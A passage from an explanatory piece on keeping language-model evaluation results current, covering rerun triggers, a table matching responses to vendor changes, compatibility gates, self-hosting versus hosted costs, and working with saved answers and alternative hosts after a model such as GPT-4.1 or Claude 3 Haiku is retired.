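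The alternative is to rerun the evaluation in response to specific events. Facchini suggests treating a retirement notice, a redirect or a changed system fingerprint as a trigger. OpenAI's fingerprints change too often under a single snapshot name to be useful for this. An alarm from a statistical change test is a better trigger, though a change that doesn't matter can set it off too.

Abraham and Bucknall propose matching the response to the change. A large shift in capabilities or refusals would require the vendor to repeat its full evaluation, a smaller drift in outputs would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a filter or system prompt would require disclosure. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations. The proposal is aimed at vendors, who know about changes that outsiders can't see, but an evaluator can grade her own response in a similar way:

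| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Retirement notice | Run the old model and its successor side by side before the shutdown |
| Redirect, or alias moved to new weights | Run the full evaluation on the new model |
| Alarm from a change test | Repeat the change test, then run a small fixed part of the evaluation; continue to a full rerun if the result has moved |
| Announced change to a filter, default or other component | Run the items most likely to show its effect |
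| No event, but the result has reached a maximum age | Run the full evaluation |

The last row covers changes that nobody announced or detected. New York's one-year limit could serve as the maximum interval, with an earlier audit whenever the vendor replaces the model. Sixty days' notice is enough to run a prepared script but may not be enough to commission an independent audit. Three days' notice is certainly too short for an audit.

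Chishti and colleagues recommend "compatibility gates", which keep a new model out of a product until it passes tests the deployer set in advance. For example, they require that over 95% of database code pass its tests, all structured output have the correct format, and no code violate security rules. The format requirement is stricter than it looks, because a model that gets the format right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of producing 100 correct outputs in a row. A gate also works only if the deployer decides when to switch, because after a redirect like Google's, the new model answers users before the deployer has tested it.

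### Self-hosting or hosted access

An evaluator who runs an open-weight model herself controls when any part of the setup changes. Facchini notes that an ordinary audit works in this case, because the organisation that relies on the result also controls the model. She has almost as much control on rented servers, since she still chooses the weights and software.

The cost per token depends mainly on how busy the server is. Suppose the server costs $24 an hour and can produce eight million tokens an hour when it handles many requests at once. At full capacity, she pays $3 per million tokens. If she spends most of the day revising prompts and the server runs at 5% of capacity, she pays $60 per million. A hosted endpoint normally charges only for the tokens she uses. Large models also need expensive servers. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so at one byte each its weights occupy 671 gigabytes,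 more than the memory of eight 80-gigabyte GPUs.

Self-hosting suits claims about the weights, such as whether training produced a certain behaviour. It is less suitable for claims about what users experience, because the services they use may add filters, hidden instructions and tighter limits. Models with private weights can't be self-hosted.

With open weights, an evaluator can run the full test on her own copy and a smaller part on the hosts people use. The copy also serves as a control for later reruns. If the copy's score changes although its weights and software are the same, the likely cause is a change in her test, such as an updated judge model. If only the hosted score changes, and by more than chance would explain, the host has probably changed something.

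### After a model is retired

When a model is no longer available, the evaluator can still analyse the answers she saved. She can apply a new scoring rule, correct an error, or have one judge grade both the saved answers and a successor's answers to the same prompts. Joshi found that his program had left out en passant, a special pawn capture, when counting the model's chances to take the royal piece. He replayed the saved games and found one additional chance in each of three sets, without sending any new requests.

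Saved answers can't show how the model would have responded to another prompt or setting. Their number also limits the precision of later comparisons, as the 60 earlier games did when Joshi compared results from different dates. When a provider announces a model's retirement, it is therefore a good time to collect extra answers, including answers to variations of the original prompts. OpenAI has set the deadline for collecting them from GPT-4.1 at January 14, 2027.

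She should test the successor in the same period, though it may not last long either. OpenAI once recommended gpt-image-2 as the replacement for gpt-image-1.5, but plans to shut down gpt-image-2 as well, in February 2027.

Some retired models remain available elsewhere:

- **Other hosts.** Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon Bedrock listed it for another 143 days. Microsoft also sets its own retirement dates, 18 months after a model's launch.
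- **Dedicated capacity.** OpenAI says that some developers may be able to arrange private access after a shutdown.
- **Downloaded weights.** DeepSeek-V3.1 left Together AI's pay-per-request service in May 2026, but its weights are public, so an evaluator with suitable hardware can still run it.

Each of these routes may change the serving stack, so a different result wouldn't show that the model itself had changed.

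Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, but says it can't keep them all available because the cost rises roughly in proportion to their number. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it has kept available since retiring it in January 2026. The company acknowledges that retirements cut researchers off from models they need for comparative studies, and hopes to make past models publicly available again. Until it does, researchers can cite results for most retired Claude models only in the past tense, with the dates when the evaluator collected the answers.
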